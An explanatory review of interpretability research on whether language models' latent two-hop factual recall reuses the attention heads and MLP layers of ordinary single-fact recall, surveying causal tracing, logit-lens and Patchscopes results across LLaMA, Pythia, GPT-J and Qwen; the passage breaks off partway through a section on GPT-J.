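# Does the second hop of latent two-hop recall reuse ordinary single-fact recall?

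## What is single-fact recall, and what would it mean to reuse it?

Latent two-hop recall is a language model's ability to answer a question that depends on two linked facts without writing down the intermediate answer. For example, a model may complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". The first fact links the song to its performer, John Lennon, and the second links Lennon to his wife, but the prompt never mentions Lennon. The recall is "latent" because it happens inside the network during one forward pass, the single run of computation that predicts the next word of a text.

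The example comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which writes a fact as a triplet of source entity, relation and target entity. A two-hop query combines two triplets, (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3), that share e2. Here the triplets are (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Of the three entities, the prompt names only e1. Lennon, e2, is the bridge entity, meaning he is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. By contrast, "The spouse of John Lennon is" is a direct question that names its subject and requires only one fact.

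Biran and colleagues began from the hypothesis that a model handles the two-hop query by running the same "knowledge-extraction module" twice. The idea is attractive partly because the network would have to store the Lennon–Ono marriage only once. Whether it holds depends on what the module consists of and whether it comes after the point in the network where Lennon is first represented.

### Parts and instruments

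The models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors from bottom to top; LLaMA 3 8B, one of the models in *Hopping Too Late*, has 32 layers. Every layer contains attention heads and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). An attention head carries information between positions: at a given token it weighs the tokens up to and including that one, and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads there. The MLP layer works on each position by itself. Both add their output to the vector already in place, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*,

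$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *h* is the vector at position *i* after layer *l*, *a* is what attention adds and *m* is what the MLP layer adds. The attention term depends on the vectors at positions 1 to *i* as layer *l*−1 left them. Two positions matter most in a two-hop query: the final position, which is the last token of the prompt ("is" in the example) and the place where the model predicts the next word, and the end of the description, which is the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, here "Imagine".

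Most of the evidence about what these parts do comes from four techniques. Patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run, layer or position to test what that activation causes. Attention knockout blocks chosen positions from attending to other positions over a range of layers. The logit lens applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer's vector, as if the network ended there. Patchscopes inserts a hidden vector into a different prompt so that the model's continuation describes what the vector encodes.

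The logit lens is easy to write down. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) gives it as

$$p_l(x \mid t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(E^{\top}\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l(t))\big)$$

with *E* the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, so that every candidate *x* gets a probability at each layer *l* and token *t*. Patchscopes takes more staging. Biran and colleagues gave the model a prompt that lists entities with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and so on) and ends in a bare "x". They then swapped the vector of "x" for the one under study and checked whether the generated text named the bridge entity. *Patchscopes* (2024), the paper behind the method, treats the logit lens and attention knockout as special configurations of the same operation, in which a vector moves from a source prompt, position and layer to a target prompt, position and layer.

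### How a model answers a direct question

The standard account of single-fact recall was developed between 2022 and 2024, mostly on GPT-2 and models of similar design. Meng and colleagues began it with causal tracing, a form of patching. They ran GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) three times on each prompt. In the clean run, the model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and the model no longer gave that answer. In the restoration run, they added the same noise but restored one vector from the clean run, at one layer and one token position. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, that vector carried information needed for the answer.

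Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP layers accounted for most of this, as restoring their contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a vector that encodes the subject and output stored properties of it, which attention at higher layers then copies to the last token. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact equally well. If they were right, a later layer could also hold the Lennon marriage, though the architecture would not require it to.

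In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) clarified what happens between the subject and the answer. They studied GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J on about 1,200 correctly answered queries each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and divided recall into three steps.

Subject enrichment comes first. At the last token of the subject, the lower MLP layers add stored attributes to the vector, regardless of which attribute the prompt asks for. Under the logit lens, GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" gives high scores to "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues measured the share of the 50 top-scoring tokens that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject, and found that it was close to half in the upper layers. Cancelling the updates of the early MLP layers cut this share by about 88%, while cancelling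 attention cut it by less than 30%. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is only approximate, especially in early layers, but its errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two interventions.

Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the final position. When Geva and colleagues knocked out attention from the final position to the tokens outside the subject, the probability of the answer fell by 35–45%. Knocking out attention to the subject's tokens reduced it by up to 60%. The drop occurred at lower layers for the relation tokens than for the subject tokens. They blocked several consecutive layers at a time because information may already have moved between positions in lower layers.

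In the last step, attribute extraction, attention heads in the upper layers read the enriched subject and bring the requested attribute to the final position. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention update had the answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. The heads do more than copy, since the answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector before a head extracted it. Extraction also depends on enrichment, as its rate dropped by up to half when the researchers gave the heads subject vectors from early layers, before enrichment was complete.

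Attention heads can store facts as well as move facts stored in MLP layers. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events, a head held the link between subject and attribute in its own parameters. These links were spread over 150 heads, most of them in layers 24 to 45 out of 48. A second hop that reused such heads would therefore also reuse some of the facts stored in them.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls one narrow kind of fact, which sport an athlete plays. In the circuit they derived, layers 0 and 1 combine the tokens of the athlete's name at its last token, the MLP layers from 2 to 6 look up the athlete, and a small group of heads, chiefly head 20 of layer 16, extracts the sport. Replacing everything above layer 16 at the name's last token with a simple linear readout lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. The lookup worked almost as well when the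 team gave the model only the name. In a direct question, then, the facts about the subject are mostly in place before the relation affects them. A two-hop query can't begin this way, because it contains no tokens of Lennon's name for the lowest layers to combine.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, again working mainly on Pythia 2.8B, found that extraction adds up four kinds of contribution at the final position. Subject heads read the subject and raise its attributes whatever the relation, so on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball". Relation heads raise many members of the requested class, such as countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do some of each, and MLP layers at the final position also raise the whole class. Often no single contribution would produce the right answer alone. The paper compares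 this to a test for divisibility by six in which one circuit adds a point for even numbers, another adds a point for multiples of three, and a fixed 1.5 is subtracted, so only numbers with both points score above zero.

In two-hop recall, if "the spouse of" activates relation heads, they will make the names of famous spouses more likely outputs, perhaps including Ono's, whether or not the network has represented Lennon anywhere. Part of the support for a correct two-hop answer may therefore have nothing to do with a second lookup, and experiments have to account for that.

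### What later work has changed

The sequence of enrichment, relation and extraction is still the usual starting point, but its account of where facts are located has held up least well. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pruned the connections of GPT-2 Medium one by one and kept those that mattered for a given type of fact. Less than a tenth of the network preserved over 70% of the original performance, but the remaining attention heads and MLP layers were spread across many depths. In TinyLLaMA they were more concentrated.

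Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) revise the older account more sharply in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. Using 2,000 facts per model in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject's tokens for the model to produce the answer, while feeding all other layers activations from a different entity. On average the attribute was ready by about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen, which agrees with the older account. But retrieving it took several layers, often with gaps between them, so the fact can't be assigned to a single layer. In about four cases out of five, the search also found a second sufficient set of layers that ended much deeper, around layer 14 in LLaMA and 18 in Qwen.

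These backup routes matter here because a second hop that starts late would need such deep machinery. The experiments show that the routes respond when researchers force the computation through them, but Hochman and colleagues leave open whether a model uses them in an undisturbed run. The measured depth of the routes also shifted by several layers when the researchers changed how they filled the skipped layers. Patchscopes could recover the entity's full name somewhere along the main route in only 12.9% of LLaMA's cases and 9.1% of Qwen's, although the models recalled the attribute every time. Failure to read "John Lennon" out of a two-hop query is therefore weak evidence that the model used no bridge entity.

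The relative importance of attention and MLP layers in recall may also depend on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models followed the familiar pattern, but in Qwen models the earliest attention layers, at the last token of the subject, mattered more than the MLP layers. However, severing those attention layers in a follow-up test barely changed the outcome, and the effect reappeared only when the layers' output was set to zero. Each test used 100 sentences. The DeepSeek model that showed the same pattern as Qwen is a distilled version built on Qwen, so it hardly counts as a separate case.

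*From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether the relation arrives before the attribute. It examines the last input token while models answer which continent a country is in. In a Qwen model, the component that specifies the requested country began to steer the computation while the answer was still forming, so the stages overlap. Gemma had a partly overlapping profile in its middle layers, and Llama showed no sustained window of this kind under the same criteria. Although the study covers only one type of question, these differences are reason enough to be cautious about applying one model's schedule of layers to another.

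### Why the second hop has to start late

None of these revisions touches a constraint that follows from the architecture itself. Each layer acts once on each position, from the bottom up. By the equation above, a vector that layer *k* completes at some position can influence only the attention and MLP terms of layer *k*+1 and beyond. So if the bridge entity forms at layer *k*, only the layers above *k* can look anything up about it. (There is a small exception. In models where attention runs before the MLP layer, and attention at layer *k* delivers the bridge entity, the MLP layer of that same layer can already use it. GPT-J and the Pythia models run the two in parallel and lack even this.)

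In a schematic model with 32 layers, MLP layers 1 to 10 might do the enriching and heads in layers 16 to 24 the extracting. These numbers are invented, and measured ones differ between models. In "The spouse of John Lennon is", the name enters before layer 1, so it passes through all ten enrichment layers. By layer 10, the vector at "Lennon" encodes who his wife is, along with much else. The heads in layers 16 to 24 then bring her name to the final position.

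In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the same ten layers enrich the song at "Imagine". If the vector there represents Lennon as the performer by layer 8, only layers 9 and 10 are left to enrich him. Layers 1 to 8 can't add what they store about Lennon's marriage, because they have already run at that position with a song as their input. The extraction heads, however, have yet to run. If Lennon instead becomes available only at the final position, brought there by a head in layer 16, no enrichment layers remain, and the model has to retrieve his wife in layers 17 to 32 without them.

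A later token doesn't let the network start again from the first layer either. The word "is" comes after "Imagine", but attention at layer 9 reads the vectors output by layer 8, so the representation of Lennon can't reach "is" before layer 9. The network can process Lennon through every layer only if it writes out his name, which then enters the first layer as new input, so written-out reasoning avoids the problem entirely.

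The argument limits where a second lookup can take place, but it does not establish that the upper layers lack the fact. Biran and colleagues thought it "quite likely" that they often do, since layers differ in function, and devised back-patching to test the idea. Back-patching takes the vector at some position in a later layer, inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer, and continues the run from there. The lower layers then run again, this time with the bridge entity as input. This can fail even if those layers hold the fact. In the circuit for athletes, the MLP layers that do the lookup take in a vector assembled from the tokens of a name, and a representation of Lennon inferred from a song may reach them in a different form. Reuse requires that the right layer come after the point where the bridge entity is worked out, and that the entity be represented in a form the layer can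 match to what it stores.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) gives another reason to qualify the ordering argument. It describes recall as probabilistic, advancing across tokens as well as layers, because the accumulated context makes some facts more likely than others. Progress on either hop can then make the other more likely to succeed, so some support for "Yoko Ono" could build up before the model has fully identified Lennon. The ordering argument constrains a lookup that takes the completed bridge entity as its input, but recall from partial cues can avoid that constraint.

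### Shared components, second copy, direct association

The second hop could relate to single-fact recall in three ways. With shared components, the heads and MLP weights that complete "The spouse of John Lennon is" also carry out the second hop. With a second copy, other layers store the marriage again and follow a similar procedure to retrieve it. With direct association, the model gets from "Imagine" and the relations to "Yoko Ono" without using Lennon, so there is no second hop. Biran and colleagues describe this last possibility as treating the whole query as a single relation, such as "the spouse of the performer of", with its own stored answers.

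Since a second copy also works from the bridge entity, one kind of test is not enough to tell the three apart.

| Intervention | Shared components | Second copy | Direct association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch another entity in for the bridge entity | The answer changes to match | The answer changes to match | The answer stays the same |
| Disable the components that answer the direct question | The second hop fails | The second hop survives | The two-hop answer survives |
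| Overwrite the fact where the direct question reads it | The two-hop answer changes | The old answer remains | The old answer remains |
| Teach a new fact through direct questions only | It also serves as a second hop | It fails as a second hop | It fails as a second hop |

Real experiments are harder to interpret than the cases in the table. Disabling a band of early layers will also break the first hop, and that failure would look like sharing. Backup routes cause the opposite error, because a second hop that survives may normally share the disabled components and switch to a deeper route only when those are unavailable. A deep route that can also answer direct questions is hard to classify, because it is a second copy relative to the main route but a shared component relative to the backup.

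To guard against direct association, Biran and colleagues removed every query that the model still answered correctly when the prompt was shortened to, for example, "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This filters out guesses based on a famous name or a strong tie between the song and Ono. It doesn't filter out stored associations that need the song and both relations together, because the model would get both shortened prompts wrong. Patching the bridge entity is the better test for those associations.

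The second hop may also reuse some steps of recall but not others. In the schematic model, the bridge entity forms at layer 8, above most of the enrichment layers but below the extraction heads, which sit in layers 16 to 24. The same heads could then serve both single-fact and two-hop questions even if the MLP layers could not. Subject heads are plausible candidates because they promote an entity's attributes whatever the relation, provided that the vector they read is similar enough to that of a named subject. But heads can extract only what some layer has added or what their own parameters hold, so even if they are shared, we would still need to find which component supplied the identity of Lennon's wife.

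## Is there a second lookup, and where does it take place?

Searching for the component that supplies the name of Lennon's wife makes sense only if the model looks her up through Lennon. Some early evidence on whether models do this came from two indirect tests. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", covering 52 combinations of relations. They ran the prompts on LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

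For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the description and recorded the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name, here Stevie Wonder. They then replaced the song with another, such as "Thriller", and checked whether the original wording had given Wonder the higher score. At the best layer, it did for 71% of prompts in the 7B model, 72% in the 13B model and 78% in the 70B model, where chance is 50%.

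The second test asked whether a stronger representation of Wonder brings the model's output closer to its output for the direct question, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Yang and colleagues measured closeness with a consistency score,

$$\mathrm{CnstScore} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{2H},\,p_{1H}) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{1H},\,p_{2H})$$

where *p*₂H and *p*₁H are the distributions over the next token for the two-hop prompt and the direct question, and *H* is cross-entropy, which grows when one distribution gives little probability to the tokens that the other favours. They nudged the vector at the end of the description in the direction that most increased Wonder's score, and recorded whether consistency rose as well. It did in 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest.

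The two tests use different measures, so the gap between 71% and 64% means little by itself. The trend with size is better evidence that the second hop is weaker, since the first hop improved in the largest model and the second did not. In the second test, a nudge counts as a success if it moves the output in the right direction, even if it is too small to change any answer. Success also varies a lot by type of prompt. For prompts about the president of the country with a given anthem, the second test succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three models.

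### Where each entity first appears

Biran and colleagues looked for the entities themselves. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each query joins a fact that leads to a well-documented bridge entity with a fact that leads away from it. To guard against shortcuts, they dropped any query the model could answer from a shortened prompt, which left between 70,334 and 74,056 queries per model. The six models were LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B.

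For each model they then drew two sets. The correct set, of 172 to 656 queries, contains cases where the model answers both the two-hop query and the first hop on its own. The incorrect set, of 202 to 595 queries, contains cases where the model answers each hop separately but fails when they are combined. They sampled both sets by type of bridge entity to keep any one type from dominating. A query could enter the correct set even if the model couldn't complete a second hop like "The spouse of John Lennon is" on its own. Some correct answers may therefore come from models that can't recall the second fact directly, and we wouldn't expect those answers to reuse single-fact recall.

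To find the entities, Biran and colleagues patched the vector from each layer into every layer of the Patchscopes prompt and sampled three continuations per patch. They counted the entity as present at a layer if any continuation named it. For the correct sets, the table shows the share of queries in which they found the entity and the average layer at which it first appeared.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity at the end of the description | Bridge entity at the final position | Answer at the final position |
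|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

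In every model, the bridge entity appears at the end of the description in an earlier layer than the answer appears at the final position. The gap is about seven layers in LLaMA 2 7B and about nine in LLaMA 2 13B, but under four of the 80 layers in LLaMA 3 70B.

In the incorrect sets, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the end of the description in 41% to 78% of queries, so many failures happen after the first hop has worked. Biran and colleagues note that the bridge entity generally appears later in these cases than in correct ones. This is true of four of the six models, most clearly LLaMA 3 8B (layer 11.9 against 8.9), but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appears slightly earlier.

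Patchscopes also found the correct answer at the final position in 33% to 65% of the queries that the models got wrong. In some of these, the model may have retrieved the answer and then output a different one. But some of the retrieval may also have happened during patching, because a vector patched into a low layer of the new prompt passes through all the layers above it. Those layers could turn a vector that encodes Lennon and the spouse relation into "Yoko Ono", even if the original run never retrieved her name. The layers in the table therefore show when an entity becomes recoverable, which may be before the model has finished computing it.

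Information must also move from "Imagine" to "is". Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the end of the description, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the model lost the answer. They also looked for the bridge entity at the final position, using Patchscopes and a logit-lens reading of what each attention and MLP layer added there. At least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 78% of correct queries for LLaMA 3 8B, 86% for LLaMA 2 7B and 97% for Pythia 6.9B. In all six models, the average layer of first detection came after the bridge entity appeared at the description and before the answer appeared at the end. That layer was 12.8 in LLaMA 2 7B, 15.5 in LLaMA 2 13B and 29.1 in LLaMA 3 70B.

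A sequential account predicts this order, but knockout can't show what information moved. A model that goes straight from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono" must also move information about the song to the final position, so blocking the same attention would break it too. Biran and colleagues also found that information moves earlier in most failed queries, at layer 8.1 against 12.8 for correct ones in LLaMA 2 7B, and took this as a sign that it leaves before the first hop is complete. But they counted any change in the generated text as a detection for failed queries, while for correct queries the model had to stop giving the right answer. The looser criterion alone could produce earlier detections.

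### Does the final position need the bridge entity?

In the simplest version of the sequential account, information about Lennon, the bridge entity, reaches the final position, and the upper layers look up his wife there. Biran and colleagues describe the second hop in roughly these terms, and conclude that the upper layers must hold the information it requires. If this version is right, the bridge entity should appear at the final position in an earlier layer than the answer. It does in LLaMA 2 7B and both Pythia models. In LLaMA 2 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and LLaMA 3 70B, the answer appears first on average, by about four and a half layers in LLaMA 3 70B.

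However, the averages cover different sets of queries. For LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes finds the bridge entity at the final position in 34% of correct queries and the answer in 71%. Suppose the answer is also found in every query where the bridge entity is, and that in those queries it appears at layer 19 on average, after the bridge entity at 18.2. If the answer appears at layer 15 on average in the 37% of queries where only the answer is found, its overall average is still 16.9. The reversed averages are therefore compatible with the bridge entity appearing before the answer in every query where both were found.

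LLaMA 3 70B is harder to explain this way. If the answer came at layer 36 whenever the bridge entity was recoverable at the final position, the remaining answers would have to appear at about layer 25 to 28, depending on how much the two groups overlap. That is around or below layer 27.1, where the bridge entity first appears at the end of the description. These figures are averages and may hide variation, but in this model at least some answers probably appear before the bridge entity is recoverable at the final position.

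One of these models shows the same order on a second dataset. *Layer-Order Inversion* applies Patchscopes to MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with two to four hops. On two-hop questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the answer appeared at the final position at layer 10.1 on average and the bridge entity at 11.8. In GPT-J the bridge entity came first, at layer 7.8, and the answer at 8.4, but discarding the Patchscopes outputs least similar to the question reversed that order too.

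One explanation is that the second lookup runs partly at the end of the description. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the words "the spouse of" come before "Imagine", so the vector at "Imagine" can combine the requested relation with the song. Once a representation of Lennon has formed there, the remaining MLP layers could add his attributes at the same token, as they do for a named subject, and attention heads could then carry Ono's name to the final position. The representation of Lennon would not have to reach that position first, or at all. This would make the second hop resemble ordinary recall more closely.

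Biran and colleagues did not test for this, because they looked for the answer only at the final position. *Layer-Order Inversion* also reports when it appears at the last token of the named entity ("Imagine" in the running example). In LLaMA 3 8B, the answer to a two-hop question first appeared there at layer 5.2 on average, shortly after the bridge entity at 4.6. The corresponding figures for GPT-J are a reason for caution, because the answer appeared at layer 3.8, before the bridge entity at 4.4 and the named entity itself at 4.8, which is the reverse of the order any lookup would produce. Some of the matches at such low layers are probably due to chance. Failing to find the answer at that token wouldn't rule out a lookup there either, since even in ordinary recall the attribute ranks low in the subject's own vector until an attention head extracts it.

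Intervening on the end of the description gives firmer evidence that the second hop reads from there. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) replaced the vector at the description's last token in a two-hop question with the model's own representation of the correct bridge entity, taken from a neutral sentence of the form "This is about [name]". The score on the second hop rose from 0.03–0.06 to 0.20–0.26, which was 60–90% of the score when the question simply named the entity. The replacement helped at layers 2 to 10 in Qwen2.5 7B and layers 6 to 12 in Qwen3 8B, but failed at late layers.

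The researchers think the replacement failed because it came too late, after the second hop had begun reading the bridge entity in the middle layers. But the failure would look the same if the entity needed several more layers at its own token to pick up attributes before anything could read them. In a further test on Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, blocking attention to the token at the end of the description from layer 24 onwards left the answers intact, while earlier layers still depended on it. The second hop therefore reads from that token across many layers, which fits a lookup spread across both positions better than a single handover followed by a lookup at the end.

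### Queries with no detectable bridge entity

Even in Biran and colleagues' correct sets, Patchscopes failed to find the bridge entity at the end of the description in a quarter to a half of the queries. In many of these cases it probably missed a bridge entity that was present, since it rarely recovered a subject's full name in Hochman and colleagues' tests of ordinary recall. The model could also be answering some of these queries without a bridge entity.

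Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, argue for the latter. They wrote 18 tasks as a composition *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f*(*x*) corresponds to the bridge entity. In one task, *x* is a film, *f* gives its director and *g* gives the director's year of birth. In another, *x* is a word, *f* gives its antonym and *g* translates the antonym into Spanish. Others involve arithmetic or string manipulation. The prompt shows ten input-output pairs and then a new input, without naming either relation. Most of the analysis uses Llama 3 3B, with checks on four other models.

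The models often fail to combine steps they can do separately. On the 3B model, composition failed in 20% to 100% of the cases where every single step succeeded, depending on the task. Across the Llama 3 family, this failure rate on four tasks fell from 72% at 1B parameters to 39% at 405B, but it did not improve between 70B and 405B.

Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens at every layer to the tokens of the final input, using only examples where the model got each step and the composition right. They recorded the reciprocal rank of *x*, *f*(*x*) and *g*(*f*(*x*)), which is 1 for the most likely token, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for the tenth. When the task was to give a word's antonym in Spanish, the English antonym rose clearly before the Spanish one. In the film task, the answer emerged with no visible trace of the director. In 82% of individual examples, the highest score for an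 intermediate value was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The visibility of intermediate values was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22), and they were also visible in many examples that the model got wrong.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then asked what distinguishes the two kinds of task. A transformer uses one vector to represent each token as input and another to score it as output. For each task, they fitted a translation (a fixed shift) from the input vector of *x* to the output vector of the final answer, and measured how well it predicted held-out examples. The better the translation fitted, the fainter the trace of the intermediate value (r² = 0.65 in Llama 3 3B and 0.66 on average across the five models). They hypothesize that pretraining makes some compositions regular enough to work as single relations, and that the model composes steps only where no such regularity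 exists. How well a translation fitted the second step alone also predicted the mechanism (r² = 0.51), but how well one fitted the first step alone predicted almost nothing (r² = 0.02).

This correlation rests on 12 tasks in the main model, because six others had too few successful examples, and several of the 12 share a first step. Some of it may come from how easily the logit lens detects the answers. The lens can show only the first token of a name, and an English antonym is probably easier to detect that way than a film director's name. Years of birth are also a narrow set of answers whose output vectors are probably similar, so a fixed shift would fit them fairly well whatever the model does in between. When Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes, the signatures looked similar but the correlation with geometry fell to r² = 0.30.

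They also ran a causal test, patching a vector from a run that was finding the German antonym of one word into layer 18 of a run that was finding the Spanish antonym of another. Among examples with a visible intermediate value, the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95 on average, and the Spanish antonym of the first word rose by 0.20. Neither run had been computing that antonym, so the second step must have operated on the swapped word. Still, the effect is modest, and the German answer rose slightly more (0.24), which suggests that the vector also carried the instruction to translate into German. The effects were smaller for the tasks that go from a product to its company and then to a headquarters or chief executive, which are closer to the Lennon example. Within those tasks, the effects were larger when the company was visible.

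A defender of the sequential account can also point to the prompts. Khandelwal and Pavlick left the relations unnamed to avoid steering the model towards composition. Their input therefore contains no phrase like "the performer of Imagine" that describes the bridge entity and gives the model a place to resolve it. Two-hop queries written out in words may trigger composition more often. Nonetheless, facts about films and their directors are ordinary, and when the model answers a query directly, there is no second lookup whose components could be shared. Experiments that average over direct and composed queries will understate how much reuse occurs in the composed ones.

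### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

*Layer-Order Inversion* raises a stronger objection, that the order of events is itself unreliable. It tested GPT-J and LLaMA 3 8B on MQuAKE, using only questions where the model answered the full question and every hop. The paper compared the layer at which the first bridge entity appeared at the last token of the named entity with the layer at which the answer appeared at the final position. On two-hop questions, the averages followed the sequential order, with the bridge entity at layer 4.6 and the answer at 10.1 in LLaMA 3. On four-hop questions, LLaMA 3 reversed this order, with the answer at 4.2 and the first bridge entity at 5.6. In GPT-J, the answer did not appear before the first bridge entity on average at any number of hops.

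Results for individual questions support the sequential account less than the two-hop averages do. In LLaMA 3, the answer appeared strictly earlier than the bridge entity in 37.2% (95% confidence interval 31.5% to 43.3%) of the 258 two-hop questions for which Patchscopes found both entities. The share rose to 46.0% for three hops and 69.8% for four.

The researchers explain this by treating an answer as the sum of several routes,

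$$P(\text{answer}) \approx w_{\text{hop}}\,(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n) + w_{\text{direct}}\,d + \text{other routes}$$

where each weight *w* is the probability that the model takes that route on the given question. On the first route it goes through every bridge entity, and *q*ᵢ is the probability that it recalls the *i*-th entity in the chain from the one before it and the relation between them. On the second it recalls the answer directly from the context, with probability *d*. In this picture the sequential pattern that Biran and colleagues found is the most likely route for short questions, and direct recall contributes an early guess that the later layers may or may not follow. It would also explain shortcuts, in which a model answers a two-hop question correctly despite not knowing one of the facts.

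The early appearances may not be real recall. As the researchers acknowledge, Patchscopes generates near-random text from low layers, and frequent entities such as countries and cities can match the answer by accident. A measure based on the *first* layer with a match is especially vulnerable, because one chance match at layer 2 determines the result regardless of what later layers show. In the four-hop result for LLaMA 3, the final answer appears at the last token at layer 4.2, slightly before the named entity becomes recoverable at its own token (4.4). The model could not have worked through four linked facts by then, so the match reflects either a guess from the wording of the question or chance. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question. The answer still appeared before the entity, but under one of the two filters the gap was less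 than a fifth of a layer (5.76 against 5.93).

The causal evidence also favours the sequential account, at least for LLaMA 3 8B, the stronger model. The researchers took an undisturbed run and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run in which they had added noise to the named entity. In GPT-J, replacing low-layer activations damaged the answer more at the last few tokens than at the named entity, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In LLaMA 3 8B, the replacements did much less damage at the last tokens than at the named entity. LLaMA 3 8B thus shows the clearest reversal of order, but its answers depend least on what its final tokens hold early on, so an early match for "Yoko Ono" is weak evidence of how it eventually arrives at her name.

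## Do the same attention heads and MLP layers carry out the second lookup?

When a model reaches "Yoko Ono" through Lennon, it recalls the same marriage that answers "The spouse of John Lennon is". To test whether it also uses the same components, researchers can prompt for the fact directly and as the second hop, then compare which components respond. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) came close to this design in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. They wanted to know why editing a fact often leaves a model's two-hop answers unchanged, and began by studying GPT-J before any edit. They used prompts from MQuAKE, keeping only facts that GPT-J could recall without examples in the prompt.

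### Erasing the bridge entity at the final position

Zhang and colleagues first used the logit lens to follow the bridge entity and the answer through the layers at the final position. Because lens probabilities vary widely between layers, they rescaled them for each token:

$$\mathrm{Info}_l(x) = \frac{p_l(x)-\min_k p_k(x)}{\max_k p_k(x)-\min_k p_k(x)}$$

where *p*ₗ(*x*) is the probability of token *x* at layer *l*, and the minimum and maximum run over all layers. One of their examples is "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", with Spain as the bridge entity and Madrid as the answer. On two-hop prompts of this kind, the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. On direct questions, the subject had no clear peak before the answer began to rise.

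The rescaling shows when a token's probability peaks but not how high it gets. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand reaches the same maximum of 1 as a token that rises to 90%. The layers also differ from those in *Layer-Order Inversion*, which used Patchscopes and found both entities in GPT-J at around layer 8. The logit lens detects an entity only once its vector resembles the model's output, so layers 15 to 24 are probably the late end of the process.

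The next experiment tested whether the model uses the bridge entity at the final position. Let *W*ᵤ be the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so that *s*ₗ = *W*ᵤ*h*ₗ holds the scores at layer *l*. Zhang and colleagues wrote down the scores they wanted, with the bridge entity's tokens pushed down to the lowest score in the vocabulary and all others unchanged. They then looked for the change to the vector that came closest to producing those scores:

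$$s_l^{*}[x]=\begin{cases}\min_y s_l[y] & \text{if } x \text{ is a token of } e_2\\ s_l[x] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$h_l^{*} = h_l + \arg\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert W_U(h_l+\Delta) - s_l^{*}\rVert^2$$

The network ran on from the altered vector, and the effect of the intervention was the drop in the answer's probability at the last layer *L*:

$$IE_h = p_L(e_3) - p_L^{*}(e_3)$$

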